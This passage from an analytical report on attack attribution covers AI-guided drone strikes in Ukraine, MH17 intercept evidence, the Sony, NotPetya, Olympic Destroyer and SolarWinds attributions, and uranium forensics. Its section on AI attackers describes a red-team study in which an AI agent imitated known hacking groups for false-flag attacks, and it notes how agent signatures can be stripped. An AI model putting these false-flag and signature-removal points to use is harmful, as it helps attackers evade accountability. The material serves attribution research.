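The rules in the table are less reliable than they look, because none of them establishes who chose the target. The stored code and the flight log are the best evidence of that, but encryption hides both. The Zaporizhzhia investigators were lucky that Russia had left the memory readable. Russia could easily encrypt the next version, and the published findings give it a reason to do so.

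Self-destruct mechanisms hinder investigators less when an attacker uses many drones, because some will fail. If each mechanism has a 95% chance of working and 100 drones come down, about five will be left to examine.

It is hardest to tell which mode a drone was in when it has both a receiver and a suitable chip, as the Kargu-2 dispute shows. The hardware rules can't settle the question in that case, and the code shows only that both modes exist. Investigators have to find the setting for that particular flight, or show from recordings that nobody was sending commands.

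### Autonomous attacks that people ordered

According to the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia deaths, operators sent the drone to a petrol station, and its software's task was to find the most damaging thing there to hit. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes the deaths as occurring without "a human in the loop", which is true at most of the drone's last moments. By sending it there, the operators directed an attack on the station, even if they did not pick a tank or the people standing nearby as the target. The drone malfunctioned and hit the wrong building, but this does not make the ordered attack an accident.

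A reported Ukrainian test gave the drones more autonomy. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut about two years earlier with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. According to a later Small Wars Journal article (2026), Kyiv has not confirmed it and officially has no systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. If the story is true, no person chose those two soldiers, but the attack was still directed because whoever launched the drones had knowingly approved the killing of anyone they encountered. It is a clear example of approval in broad terms, one of the five explanations for the grid attack.

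Evidence of autonomy can even strengthen the case that someone ordered an attack. Somebody has to train a drone to recognise propane tanks, load pictures of the route to a particular city and send it off with explosives on board. An AI agent with general-purpose tools can end up carrying out an attack during a software test, but it is hard to see how a drone prepared this way could have been built for anything other than an attack.

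A state that denies ordering an attack could blame the drone's autonomy only if the drone had departed from what it was prepared to do. Investigators can check this by comparing the stored route and the targets the software was trained to attack with what the drone hit. If a drone with a route to an ammunition depot and training on military lorries had struck a hospital 30 km away, a fault or false navigation signals would be a serious possibility. If it had struck a lorry at the depot, the claim that it acted on its own would be no excuse. The test is less useful for a drone with very general instructions, since almost anything it hits would be consistent with them.

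The comparison also cannot identify the people involved. Code shows what engineers trained the drone to do, and a stored route shows where somebody sent it. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) cites "preliminary data" that Russia's 50th Separate Unmanned Systems Brigade was flying the new Molniyas around Zaporizhzhia, but does not explain where the data came from. Investigators could not identify the brigade from an Nvidia module that anyone can buy, or tell from a list of targets which of its officers had approved the petrol station as a target. They are more likely to learn who approved it from what the officers said to one another.

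## Intercepted communications and the downing of flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile hit Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Investigators had many recordings of commanders talking to one another. The attack did not involve AI, but few public records show in such detail how far intercepted calls can help trace a weapon to the people who controlled it.

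The missile came from a field controlled by the Donetsk People's Republic (DPR), a separatist group that Russia supported. The Netherlands, Australia, Malaysia, Belgium and Ukraine investigated the attack together.

### From the missile to the men who moved it

Metal fragments identified the type of weapon. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service (2021), in its closing argument, counted 370 of them from bodies, flight documents and wreckage. One from the captain's body was shaped like a bow tie. Even the Russian manufacturer, Almaz-Antey, says that only one type of warhead for its Buk anti-aircraft missile contains pieces of this shape. Melted cockpit glass on the fragment showed that it had come from outside the plane. The defence objected that the fragment weighed only 5.7 grams, while an intact bow tie weighs 8.1. According to The Hague District Court's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing*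 (2022), a test detonation showed that bow ties can lose this much weight, since some weighed only 2.5 grams afterwards. Both Russia and Ukraine had Buks, however, so the fragments couldn't show whose missile it was.

Photographs taken from two towns helped locate the launch site. They showed the missile's smoke trail, and their lines of sight crossed just west of the village of Pervomaiskyi. Satellite images from 20 July showed a blackened patch in a field there that was absent on 16 July.

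Seven videos and three photographs show the launcher, a tracked vehicle with its own radar. On 17 July a truck carried it east from Donetsk with four missiles on board, and the launcher then drove south towards the field under its own power. A video from the next morning shows it with one missile missing. According to the Joint Investigation Team's *Transcript of press conference JIT MH17 on 8 February 2023* (2023), 15 features of this launcher matched one in a Russian military convoy that had left Kursk in June. The match led investigators to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade.

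Phone-mast records linked particular men to the launcher by showing that its escorts' phones moved along the same route. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service and the defence agreed that mast records alone cannot determine a phone's exact position, so they mainly served to check other evidence.

The intercepted calls showed who had given instructions. They involved four men: Igor Girkin, the DPR's "defence minister"; Sergei Dubinskiy, a senior commander under him; Leonid Kharchenko, who escorted the launcher; and Oleg Pulatov, who commanded troops in the area.

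| Time on 17 July | What the recordings contain |
|---|---|
| Morning | Dubinskiy tells Kharchenko to take the Buk to Pervomaiske and guard it, then tells Pulatov that it is coming |
| 14:10 | Kharchenko's last recorded call before the launch |
| About 16:20 | No recording (the missile hits MH17) |
| 16:48 | Kharchenko tells Dubinskiy that they have shot down a "Sushka", a Sukhoi warplane |
| 18:44 | Pulatov tells Kharchenko that a Sushka shot down the airliner and their side then shot down the Sushka |
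| 19:52 | Dubinskiy asks Pulatov whether their Buk fired |
| Just before 20:00 | Dubinskiy asks Kharchenko whether their own side hit the airliner |
| 20:30 | Girkin orders Dubinskiy to evacuate a "damaged tank", which prosecutors take to mean the Buk |

The calls after the launch come close to a confession because the men admitted that their Buk had fired. They settled on a false story that it had shot down a military aircraft. Neither Russian nor Ukrainian radar data showed a military aircraft near MH17, and nobody found a second wreck, so the airliner was the only plane their Buk could have shot down.

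Dubinskiy's questions suggest real surprise, which supports the court's view that the crew mistook MH17 for a military plane. But he had congratulated Kharchenko when he thought the Buk had hit a warplane, so his questions are not evidence that he didn't want it to shoot down an aircraft.

### Checking the recordings

The recordings came from the SBU, Ukraine's security service, which was already tapping separatist commanders' phones before the attack. The SBU also made the first selection of calls. Ukraine was at war with these men, so its partners had good reason to check its evidence, and according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *The criminal investigation by the Joint Investigation Team (JIT)* they did so throughout. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation of telecommunications* describes the main methods:

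- Investigators measured the mobile network on the ground and compared the results with providers' records, to establish which masts the phones had used.
- For international calls, they checked whether phone companies abroad had recorded the same calls.
- They asked participants whether they recognised their own voices, and asked witnesses about the others.
- They compared what the callers said with public information from the same period.
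- Forensic experts examined allegations of tampering.

Investigators from outside Ukraine picked most of the calls they analysed from a much larger collection, so a forger would have had to fake many calls without knowing which ones the investigators would choose. These checks can show that a call took place, but not that the SBU handed over every relevant call. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts in the Hugging Face case had the same weakness.

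The foreign phone records are probably the most valuable of these checks today. Voice cloning has made it much easier to fake a conversation than it was in 2014, but a forger would still need a matching entry in the records of a company in another country.

Critics disputed the authenticity of the recordings. A Malaysian investigator, A. Rosen, called at least one conversation fake after studying clips that the SBU had put on YouTube. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service (2020) replied that the clips had been edited but the case file contained the complete calls. A speaker in one conversation that Rosen had called fake had also publicly confirmed taking part in it.

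In July 2014, Russia's defence ministry accepted a video of the launcher as genuine but claimed that it was filmed in a town under Ukrainian control. In 2018 the ministry said that the footage was manipulated, but the Netherlands Forensic Institute found no sign of this. Russia also pointed out that one online copy of another video had an encoding date of 16 July, the day before the attack. Prosecutors asked for an expert examination because this claim was specific enough to test. The court's experts found no manipulation. Prosecutors noted that nobody can usefully investigate a general claim that all the calls are fake.

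Dubinskiy alleged outside court that the recordings had been manipulated, although Meduza (2022) reports that the suspects did not dispute them. Pulatov, the only suspect who sent lawyers to the trial, did not dispute the recordings but said that the separatists had staged the calls to make the enemy believe they had a working Buk. Voice analysis and phone records cannot refute this claim, because a staged call would still contain the speakers' real voices and appear in the phone records. The Hague District Court rejected the claim because other evidence showed that there was a Buk and that it had fired.

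The court also thought it inconceivable that anyone could have fabricated so much evidence of different types so quickly. The argument is convincing mainly because the evidence came from different sources. The calls came through the SBU, but the fragments came from the wreckage and the victims' bodies, and the man who photographed the smoke trail from Torez gave investigators his camera and memory card.

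### Convictions without the order to fire

On 17 November 2022 the court convicted Girkin, Dubinskiy and Kharchenko of murder, sentenced them to life imprisonment in their absence, and acquitted Pulatov. It could not establish what the crew had done, who had told them to fire, or why, but it found that the launch was deliberate because firing a Buk requires a trained crew to follow a set procedure. In the court's view, mistaking the airliner for a military plane did not remove the intent, because the separatists had no right to shoot down military planes either.

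The verdicts on Girkin and Pulatov show how broadly a court can interpret approval. The court convicted Girkin, although nothing proved that he had known about this launcher before it fired, because he had the authority to decide whether to use such a weapon and accepted attacks of this kind. He had asked for better anti-aircraft weapons, his forces had already shot down several aircraft, and he helped to remove the launcher after MH17 was shot down. The court acquitted Pulatov, who knew about the launcher and raised no objection, because nothing suggested that he could have overruled Dubinskiy's order to Kharchenko.

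By this reasoning, a commander who could have stopped an AI weapon and accepted such attacks would be responsible even without knowing about the particular attack, but an officer who knew about the weapon and had no power over it would not be. Other courts may require more knowledge than the Dutch court did, as the *Blaškić* appeal suggests.

Intercepts also helped show who controlled the separatists. Four days after the crash, the DPR's "prime minister", Alexander Borodai, rang a Russian number and asked for "the boss" because he needed instructions on how to handle it. Since Borodai held the highest office in the DPR, the court inferred that his boss represented the Russian authorities. It concluded that Russia had overall control of the DPR. Overall control is a looser standard than the effective control the International Court of Justice required in *Nicaragua*.

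Russia denied any such role and did not accept the DPR's fighters as its own. The court therefore held that the accused did not have the immunity from prosecution that soldiers in a war between states can sometimes claim.

### The crew and the Kremlin

Investigators never identified the Buk launcher's crew. The Joint Investigation Team found that a phone number attributed to one crew member was active in Ukraine only on 17 July. Nobody had tapped it, and it had no contact with any tapped number. In the brigade's transport orders, the team found the names of 193 soldiers sent to the border region from 15 July. Of those who might have been there at the right time, 35 officers had the rank and position to operate a Buk launcher. Three officers' names came up in second-hand information, but the team could not confirm that any of them had taken part.

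The evidence about Vladimir Putin concerns the supply of the weapon, not the order to fire it. In early June 2014 the separatists were asking Russia for better air defences. In a call on 7 June, an aide to Sergei Aksyonov, the Russian-backed leader of Crimea, said the decision had to wait because the only person who could make it was at a summit in France. Putin had been in France on 5 and 6 June. Later that month, officials agreed to submit a request for heavier anti-aircraft systems to Putin and the defence minister. The team found that this request was granted, but does not know whether it mentioned a Buk.

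In February 2023 the team reported "strong indications" that Putin had decided to supply the Buk, or at least a heavier air-defence system, but said the evidence was not conclusive. Even conclusive evidence of that decision would not have shown who ordered the crew to fire on 17 July.

Other calls might have brought investigators closer. On the day of the attack, Borodai spoke more than 20 times with Andrei Burlaka, a general in Russia's FSB security service. Both used encrypted phones, so the team does not know what they said. The number of calls proves little, since the two men were in contact almost every day and had heavy fighting, and then a disaster, to discuss. Calls in the minutes before the launch would be more suspicious than calls in the evening, but they too could have been about something else.

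| Date | Finding | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | The launcher came from Russia | about 2 years |
| 2018 | It belonged to the 53rd Brigade | about 4 years |
| November 2022 | The Dutch court convicts three men | 8 years 4 months |
| February 2023 | Strong indications about Putin, but too little evidence to prosecute higher officials | just over 8½ years |
| May 2025 | The ICAO Council rules against Russia | nearly 11 years |
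| July 2025 | The European Court of Human Rights holds Russia responsible | nearly 11 years |

ICAO (2025), the UN's civil aviation agency, announced that Russia had failed to uphold its obligations under international air law. This was the first time the ICAO Council had decided the merits of a dispute between states. Two months later, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the deaths. According to the Government of the Netherlands (*European Court of Human Rights*, 2025), the judges also found that Russia had not investigated properly or cooperated enough, and that its denials had added to the relatives' suffering.

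Both rulings concerned the state, so neither required the name of a soldier or the text of an order. Russia's refusal to cooperate protected its officers from prosecution much more than it protected the state from blame. Russia still contests the findings. РИА Новости's *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026) reported in June that Russia would try to overturn the ICAO decision. In November, ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026) reported that Russia wanted to use a case at the International Court of Justice to expose bias among the investigators and courts.

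### What intercepts could show about an AI weapon

If the weapon had been autonomous, there would have been no crew to identify, but its operators might still have exchanged messages with it and with one another.

| Intercept | What it would indicate | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Tasking: the message that gives the weapon its task | What the operator asked for | A later message may have changed the task, and a vague task may show only broad approval |
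| Telemetry: the weapon's reports on its position and actions | The operator had the means to know what it was doing | Perhaps nobody read the reports |
| An attempt to recall the weapon | Somebody wanted to stop it and, if it carried on, could not | The operator may have ordered the attack and then changed its mind, or staged the recall |
| Operators' surprise afterwards | They did not expect this result | They may have ordered a different attack, as the separatists apparently did |

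An operator who recalls a weapon before it does any harm gives up the attack, so an early recall is fairly good evidence that the operator did not want the attack to go ahead. A recall sent afterwards is weaker evidence, because the operator gives up nothing by sending it. Telemetry is more useful when investigators also have the operator's replies. If a weapon reported for an hour that it was approaching a power station, and its operators corrected its speed but didn't call it back, they would have a hard time claiming that they had lost control.

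Gaps in the recorded calls are hard to interpret. Kharchenko's last recorded call came more than two hours before the missile hit MH17, and Pulatov's came half an hour before that. Prosecutors called this "radio silence", but people controlled the launcher throughout. After the Buk reached Snizhne, Pulatov and someone using a phone attributed to its crew tried to call each other but did not get through. The court could not tell from this whether Pulatov had played any part in the launch.

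An AI weapon on a pre-authorised mission might be just as quiet, because its operators could give it the whole task beforehand and then avoid all contact so that the enemy could not detect or jam its signals. A weapon that had escaped control might also be silent, because its link had failed or it no longer responded. If silence is about equally probable in both cases, its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

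The activity around the silence may be more informative. Repeated commands without a reply, or a sudden burst of calls among the operators, would suggest they had expected to stay in contact. If earlier missions had been equally quiet and the weapon had always reported back on schedule, the silence was probably planned. The victim could make this comparison only if it had been listening long before the attack, as the SBU was.

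### Why the best intercept may stay secret

The SBU published intercepted calls on the evening of the attack. It probably gave up little by doing so, because commanders who discuss a missile launcher on ordinary mobile phones in a war zone must expect somebody to be listening. A state that can read the encrypted link between a rival's military command and its AI weapon has much more to lose. Once it publishes a message, the rival will know that the link is compromised and replace it, and the state may then miss the next order during a crisis. Publishing messages that spies copied from inside the rival's network carries the same risk.

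The victim could publish a summary, but outsiders would have to take its word, as they do with most of Anthropic's evidence that the Chinese state was behind the Claude Code campaign. The Joint Investigation Team also kept some of its findings secret for security and privacy reasons.

A compromise might resemble how the Dutch courts handled M58, an anonymous witness to the launch. An examining magistrate first questioned M58 without the prosecution or defence present, and defence lawyers later had several days to ask their own questions. Judges from a neutral country could likewise examine a secret intercept and announce whether they found it authentic. But they would struggle to check it as thoroughly as investigators checked the MH17 calls. Those checks involved asking phone companies, witnesses and the speakers themselves, any of whom might reveal the secret.

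## Four cyberattacks and the time it took to name their authors

Governments that blame another state for a cyberattack often keep their best evidence secret, for the same reason they protect intercepts. After hackers disabled thousands of computers at Sony Pictures in 2014, the FBI took less than a month to accuse North Korea and withheld part of its evidence. In three later cases, Western governments took between four months and more than two and a half years to formally accuse Russia. All four cases show how attribution works when people carry out the attack.

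### How analysts link an intrusion to a state

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide attribution into three levels. At the tactical level, analysts ask how the intruder got in and what the code did. At the operational level, they classify the operation and profile the attacker. At the strategic level, they ask who was responsible, why, and what response would be appropriate. Uncertainty usually grows from the tactical level to the strategic one, because code can show how a program spread but rarely why somebody released it.

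Analysts rely on five main kinds of clue:

| Clue | Example | When it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise, such as a known network address or file hash | Administrators scan their networks for hashes of known malware | The attacker has switched to new addresses and files |
| Shared code | The spying program Duqu shared rare modules with Stuxnet, which sabotaged an industrial plant | Many attackers use the same module |
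| Shared infrastructure | US prosecutors cited domain name servers when they charged five Chinese officers in 2014 | The attacker hijacked or rented the server |
| Working hours | The same officers' servers went quiet overnight, at weekends and at lunchtime in Shanghai | Several countries share the time zone |
| Choice of target | The code in an operation called Ouroboros searched for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue" | Many states want the same information |

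These clues mostly link one intrusion to another. Analysts usually need other evidence to link a group of intrusions to a government. Rid and Buchanan describe how the security company CrowdStrike used registration data to connect the handle "cpyy" to a man named Chen Ping. Photographs in his online album then led the company to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit.

States can also use sources that private companies don't have. When intruders stole data from the Pentagon and NASA in the late 1990s, US investigators combined the forensic evidence with intercepts and human sources. They also checked old overhead images to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment on suspected buildings. This allowed them to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

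### Sony Pictures

Sony Pictures confirmed the attack in late November 2014. On 19 December, the FBI announced that it had enough information to conclude that the North Korean government was responsible. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation* gives three grounds:

1. The malware resembled earlier North Korean malware in specific lines of code, encryption algorithms and methods of deleting data.
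2. Addresses associated with known North Korean infrastructure had communicated with addresses written into the malware.
3. The tools resembled those in a North Korean attack on South Korean banks and media in March 2013.

The first and third grounds are both comparisons of tools, so a forger could have produced both matches by copying North Korean code. They also hold only if the FBI attributed the earlier attacks correctly. The second is harder to fake, because a forger would have had to control machines in North Korea's infrastructure, but outsiders could not check it.

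Some experts didn't believe the FBI. Rogers Park Bench's *FBI blames North Korea for Sony cyber* (2014), a blog post that collects press reports, quotes Sam Glines of the security company Norse as saying that the North Koreans were "unequivocally" not responsible. Norse suspected disgruntled employees and thought that North Korea had only praised the attack afterwards. An insider's involvement could explain the attackers' knowledge of Sony's network, but not the traffic from North Korean addresses.

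In January 2015 the New York Times reported that the NSA had broken into North Korean networks years before the Sony attack, and that evidence from this access had helped convince President Obama. The FBI did not mention such access in its statement, but said it could not share everything because it had to protect sources and methods. If the report is right, the access explains why the accusation came so quickly with so little public evidence, and the critics were judging only the weaker part of the case.

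The FBI was probably right, but in December 2014 outsiders had to take much of its case on trust. US prosecutors published far more detail in 2018, when they charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok.

### NotPetya

NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data. The malware spread to companies around the world, although Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. This made Russia an obvious suspect, and Ukraine's security service blamed it within days.

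Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia on 15 February 2018, 233 days after the attack. A month earlier, the Washington Post had reported that the CIA concluded in November, with high confidence, that Russian military intelligence was responsible. By that account, it took about five months to reach the finding and another three to announce it.

The delay before the public accusation was therefore partly a political choice. Governments have to decide whether an accusation is worth the diplomatic damage, what evidence they can reveal and which allies will join in. The White House made its statement only hours after Britain's, so the two governments had probably coordinated.

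In the British announcement, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible. Ministers went further and blamed the Russian government. DW quotes the British wording as "the Russian government, specifically the Russian military". The White House called the attack part of the Kremlin's effort to destabilise Ukraine and gave no confidence level.

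### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer hit the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang and disrupted thousands of computers supporting the Games. According to *Identifying Authorship Style in Malicious Binaries* (2021), its makers planted false evidence by reusing code from other groups' campaigns and using different languages in the comments, user interface and function names. Analysts found these artifacts at different times and variously blamed groups from Russia, Iran, China and North Korea.

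The most convincing false clue in Olympic Destroyer was a Rich header, a short hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools add to a Windows program, listing which versions of the tools made its parts. The header in the malware's data-wiping component exactly matched one from malware by Lazarus, a North Korean group. Few analysts would have expected anyone to forge such an obscure record.

The security company Kaspersky compared the header with the rest of the program and found that they didn't match. The header listed tools from the 1990s, but the program contained code that only a much newer version of the tools would have produced. Somebody must therefore have copied the header from the Lazarus malware. Kaspersky published this finding in March 2018, a month after the attack.

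That check ruled out one piece of evidence against North Korea but did not identify the real attacker. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025) says that mistakes such as reusing infrastructure led to the identification of Sandworm, a group within the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

The possibility of planted evidence limits how much any copyable clue can prove. Suppose a North Korean program would certainly carry this header, and an innocent match is practically impossible. If one in 50 other attackers would plant the header to frame North Korea, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 50, however rare the header is. If one in five would, the ratio cannot exceed 5, and an analyst who started at even odds would end up 83% confident that the program was North Korean.

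On 24 February 2018, 15 days after the ceremony, the Washington Post quoted anonymous US officials who blamed Russian military spies and said they had tried to make the attack look North Korean. The official accusation came on 15 October 2020, two years and eight months after the attack, when a US grand jury indicted six GRU officers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* lists two of them as having developed components of both NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer.

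Part of the delay arose because prosecutors, unlike an anonymous official, had to name individuals and prepare a case that they could in principle prove beyond reasonable doubt. The charges are still only accusations, and a conviction seems unlikely while the officers stay in Russia.

### SolarWinds

In December 2020, US agencies learned that intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. The code affected about 18,000 customers, though the intruders broke into far fewer. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo soon said publicly that Russia was "clearly" behind the attack, according to ITPro's *US, UK say Russia was behind SolarWinds hack*, but President Trump publicly suggested that it might be China.

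On 5 January 2021, four agencies said the attacker was "likely Russian in origin". CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2021) added that the FBI was still analysing the evidence to attribute the attack further. On 15 April, the White House's *Fact Sheet Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) formally named the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and said the intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in this.

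"Likely" is a degree of probability and "high confidence" is a confidence level, so the change in wording does not by itself show a rise from moderate to high probability. The April statement was also more specific, since it named an agency and not just a country. In Britain, the NCSC's *UK and US call out Russia for SolarWinds compromise* (2021) gave a probability for the same agency, calling the SVR's responsibility "highly likely".

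Investigators may have needed those three months to identify the SVR, but the date of the attribution probably also depended on the other measures announced with it. A new president had taken office in January, and the White House named the SVR when it announced the expulsion of ten Russian diplomatic staff and sanctions for election interference and the occupation of Crimea.

| Attack | Formal accusation | Time taken | Stated confidence |
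|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | FBI statement, 19 December 2014 | under a month | "enough information to conclude" |
| NotPetya | UK and US statements, 15 February 2018 | 7½ months | "almost certainly" (UK); none given (US) |
| Olympic Destroyer | US indictment, 15 October 2020 | 2 years 8 months | none; criminal charges |
| SolarWinds | US and UK statements, 15 April 2021 | 4 months after discovery | "high confidence" (US); "highly likely" (UK) |

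The SolarWinds figure would be about 13 months if it started from spring 2020, when the intruders began distributing the malicious updates.

### How often and how fast attackers are named

These four cases are famous, and governments put more effort into investigating attacks that cause more damage. The *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by Heidelberg University, contains 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024.

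EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker* reports that the vast majority of recorded incidents are eventually attributed, most of them within four months of the incident's start. Some attributions take 50 months or longer. Official accusations and criminal charges take longer than leaks or attackers' claims of responsibility.

These figures are less encouraging for an investigator than they look. They include attackers who named themselves, which criminals do to pressure victims. They also count attributions rather than incidents, so unsolved cases don't affect the four-month figure. If analysts attribute 50 of 100 incidents within four months, 20 later and 30 never, then 71% of the attributions came within four months, but only half of the incidents were attributed in that time. The dataset also relies on public information, so it misses attacks that no one noticed.

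*Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026), a newer paper using the same data, is more pessimistic and describes a pattern of most incidents being unattributed. Ransomware is an exception because the gangs usually name themselves, but even so, only 23 of 41 ransomware attacks in the EU in 2025 had a publicly named culprit. Most of those attributions named a gang but no country. The two accounts may differ because recent incidents have had less time to be solved and because the newer paper concentrates on the EU.

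The paper also describes an intrusion at Germany's air traffic control in August 2024. Media reports blamed Russia shortly afterward, but the German government did not do so officially until 2025. EuRepoC found no joint attribution by several countries for any specific incident in the EU that year.

### Which assumptions an AI attacker weakens

Working hours are a useful clue only if a person has to be awake for the attack to continue. They are of very little use when an AI agent runs unattended for days, because it can work through the night or its operator can have it keep another country's office hours. They still help when people approve each stage, as GTG-1002's operators did, but they then show when the supervisors were working.

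When an AI agent writes code, habits in that code are evidence about the model or harness instead of the programmer. *AgenTag* (2026) tested whether a classifier could tell AI coding agents apart by their contributions to software projects. The agents' descriptions of their changes identified them almost as well as all the evidence combined. The code itself was the weakest clue, although code style is usually the main clue for identifying human programmers.

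Some of these signatures are also easy to remove. When the researchers deleted every marker that disclosed an agent's identity, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, fell by only 0.009 for OpenAI's Codex but by 0.271 for Claude Code, which adds a line naming itself. An attacker would presumably turn that line off, though investigators may still be able to trace the person behind the agent through an online handle or photo album.

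Analysts also assume that effort is scarce. Rid and Buchanan suggest that the resources an attacker spends on a target can show how much it values that target, and that repeated attacks on the same target may point to a large, badly coordinated organisation. An agent lets an attacker mount elaborate or repeated attacks with little effort. One expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* expected a person to disguise a single function in a program, but an autonomous AI to disguise the whole codebase as thoroughly as a state would.

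All three experts in that study considered output patterns such as this the best sign of an autonomous AI. This is plausible, but three interviews don't test it. A person can also ask an agent to be thorough, so thoroughness is better evidence that an AI did the work than that the AI acted without direction. HiddenLayer's finding about the tools used against Hugging Face is another reason not to treat effort as a sign of state backing.

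The assumption of a stable toolset has been tested most directly. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five known hacking groups, using instructions based on their public profiles in MITRE ATT&CK. Three of the five are the groups that analysts blame for the four attacks above: Lazarus for Sony, Sandworm for NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer, and the SVR's hackers for SolarWinds. The agent attacked two simulated networks, each with an AI defender. All ten attacks on a company network succeeded, while the ten on a better-segmented military network failed or ended in stalemate.

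In the successful attacks, 55% (Lazarus) to 80% (the SVR's group) of the agent's techniques appeared in the profile of the group it was imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude that almost anyone with access to a model could now run a false-flag operation.

Their other results suggest that the agent was often too generic to resemble any particular group. Whichever group it was imitating, it began by scanning the network, looking for services and guessing passwords. In eight of the ten successful attacks it also took over the defenders' management software, which was in none of the profiles. Long lists of common techniques tend to overlap, so the 55–80% figure would be more impressive if the same techniques matched the other groups' profiles much less well.

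The experiment also used only one attacking model, and several of the researchers work for the company that makes the harness. More importantly, the agent did not write custom malware or use encrypted control channels, whereas the FBI's public case against North Korea relied on malware and infrastructure. The experiment therefore shows that lists of techniques are poor evidence, but not that the whole method fails.

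Imitation will probably improve, though. The forgers of Olympic Destroyer copied a header but overlooked the rest of the program. An AI agent could check a forgery for mismatches between the two before using it, or avoid them by building the program with the old tools. As planting evidence gets easier, more attackers will do it, and any clue that can be copied will become weaker evidence.

The effect may be smaller for the most advanced attackers. An article in Lawfare argues that automation may make their work worse and easier to detect, and that models add errors of their own. If so, the best state hackers may keep doing the difficult parts by hand and leaving human traces. This argument may not hold for long, because models are improving quickly.

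AI can also help investigators. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) estimates that a well-supported attribution takes weeks of focused analyst work, and proposes agents that gather evidence, suggest culprits and flag contradictions. These agents would shorten the technical stage, but not the months that governments spend deciding whether to name a culprit publicly. Investigators would also need to check the agents' conclusions. Balassone and colleagues cite research in which language models gave inconsistent and overconfident attributions.

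Evidence from inside the attacker's systems depends least on these four assumptions. Conscia's *How AI agents could make threat attribution harder* suggests that attribution may come to depend on this kind of privileged access. The United States reportedly had it in the Sony case because the NSA had broken into the attacker's systems years earlier. A state without that access would have to rely on clues that an AI attacker can change or copy.

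The four accusations also relied on the assumption that people at the GRU or the SVR had meant to attack, even if NotPetya's makers may not have intended it to spread so far. Governments could take that intent for granted once they had identified the agency, so they did not need to publish an order, and none of them did. They could not have assumed intent if a military's AI agent had carried out the attack.

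## Nuclear forensics and the uranium seized in Bulgaria in 1999

Much of the evidence in a cyberattack is code and habits that another attacker can copy. Uranium is harder to counterfeit because changing its mix of isotopes (atoms of the same element that differ in mass) takes an enrichment plant or a reactor. Nuclear forensics uses this mix, along with impurities, particles and packaging, to work out where a material came from. In its best-known case, scientists learned a great deal about four grams of smuggled uranium, including roughly when it was last purified, but they could not say for certain which plant had made it.

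### The car at Rousse

On 29 May 1999, a Bulgarian customs officer at Rousse, a Danube crossing into Romania, suspected a driver of smuggling. According to *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* (GAO, 2002), an account by the US Congress's audit office, the driver's papers included a document describing uranium, and he tried to bribe the officer. A search then revealed a lead container inside an air compressor in the boot. The Center for Public Integrity (2015), an investigative news organisation, reports that the driver said he had bought the material in Moldova and was on his way back after failing to find a buyer in Turkey.

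The container held yellow wax around a sealed glass ampoule of black powder. Bulgarian scientists identified the powder as highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% of the atoms are uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, compared with about 0.7% in natural uranium. According to David Smith's *Case Studies of a Nuclear Forensics Examination* (2021), Bulgaria began working with the United States on the sample in 2000, and the sample went to American national laboratories. Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, published the results.

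### What the laboratory could rule out

Sidney Niemeyer and Ian Hutcheon of Livermore summarised the work in *Advances in Destructive and Non-Destructive Analysis for Environmental Monitoring and Nuclear Forensics* (2003), the proceedings of an International Atomic Energy Agency conference.

| Evidence | Finding | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium isotopes | 72.7% uranium-235 and 12.1% uranium-236 | the uranium had been in a reactor |
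| Other radioactive traces | three fission products and 3 parts per billion of plutonium | somebody had reprocessed used fuel |
| Impurities | about 600 parts per million, mostly sulphur, chlorine, iron and bromine | too many for a laboratory-scale operation |
| Powder | very uniform grains, 160 nanometres across on average | highly unusual for reactor fuel |
| Wax | coloured with barium chromate | the pigment is rare in the United States but common in Eastern Europe, China, India and Brazil |
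| Paper | fibres from both softwood and hardwood | the trees did not grow in North America or Western Europe |
| Lead | hardened with 5% antimony | the ore was not American, but several European and Asian mines fit |
| Ampoule | ordinary borosilicate glass | very little by itself |

The uranium isotopes were the most informative. Uranium-236 is almost absent in nature. It forms when an atom of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting, so a share of 12.1% meant that the uranium had spent a long time in a reactor. Niemeyer and Hutcheon concluded that the fuel had originally contained 90% uranium-235 and that the reactor had used up about half of the uranium-235.

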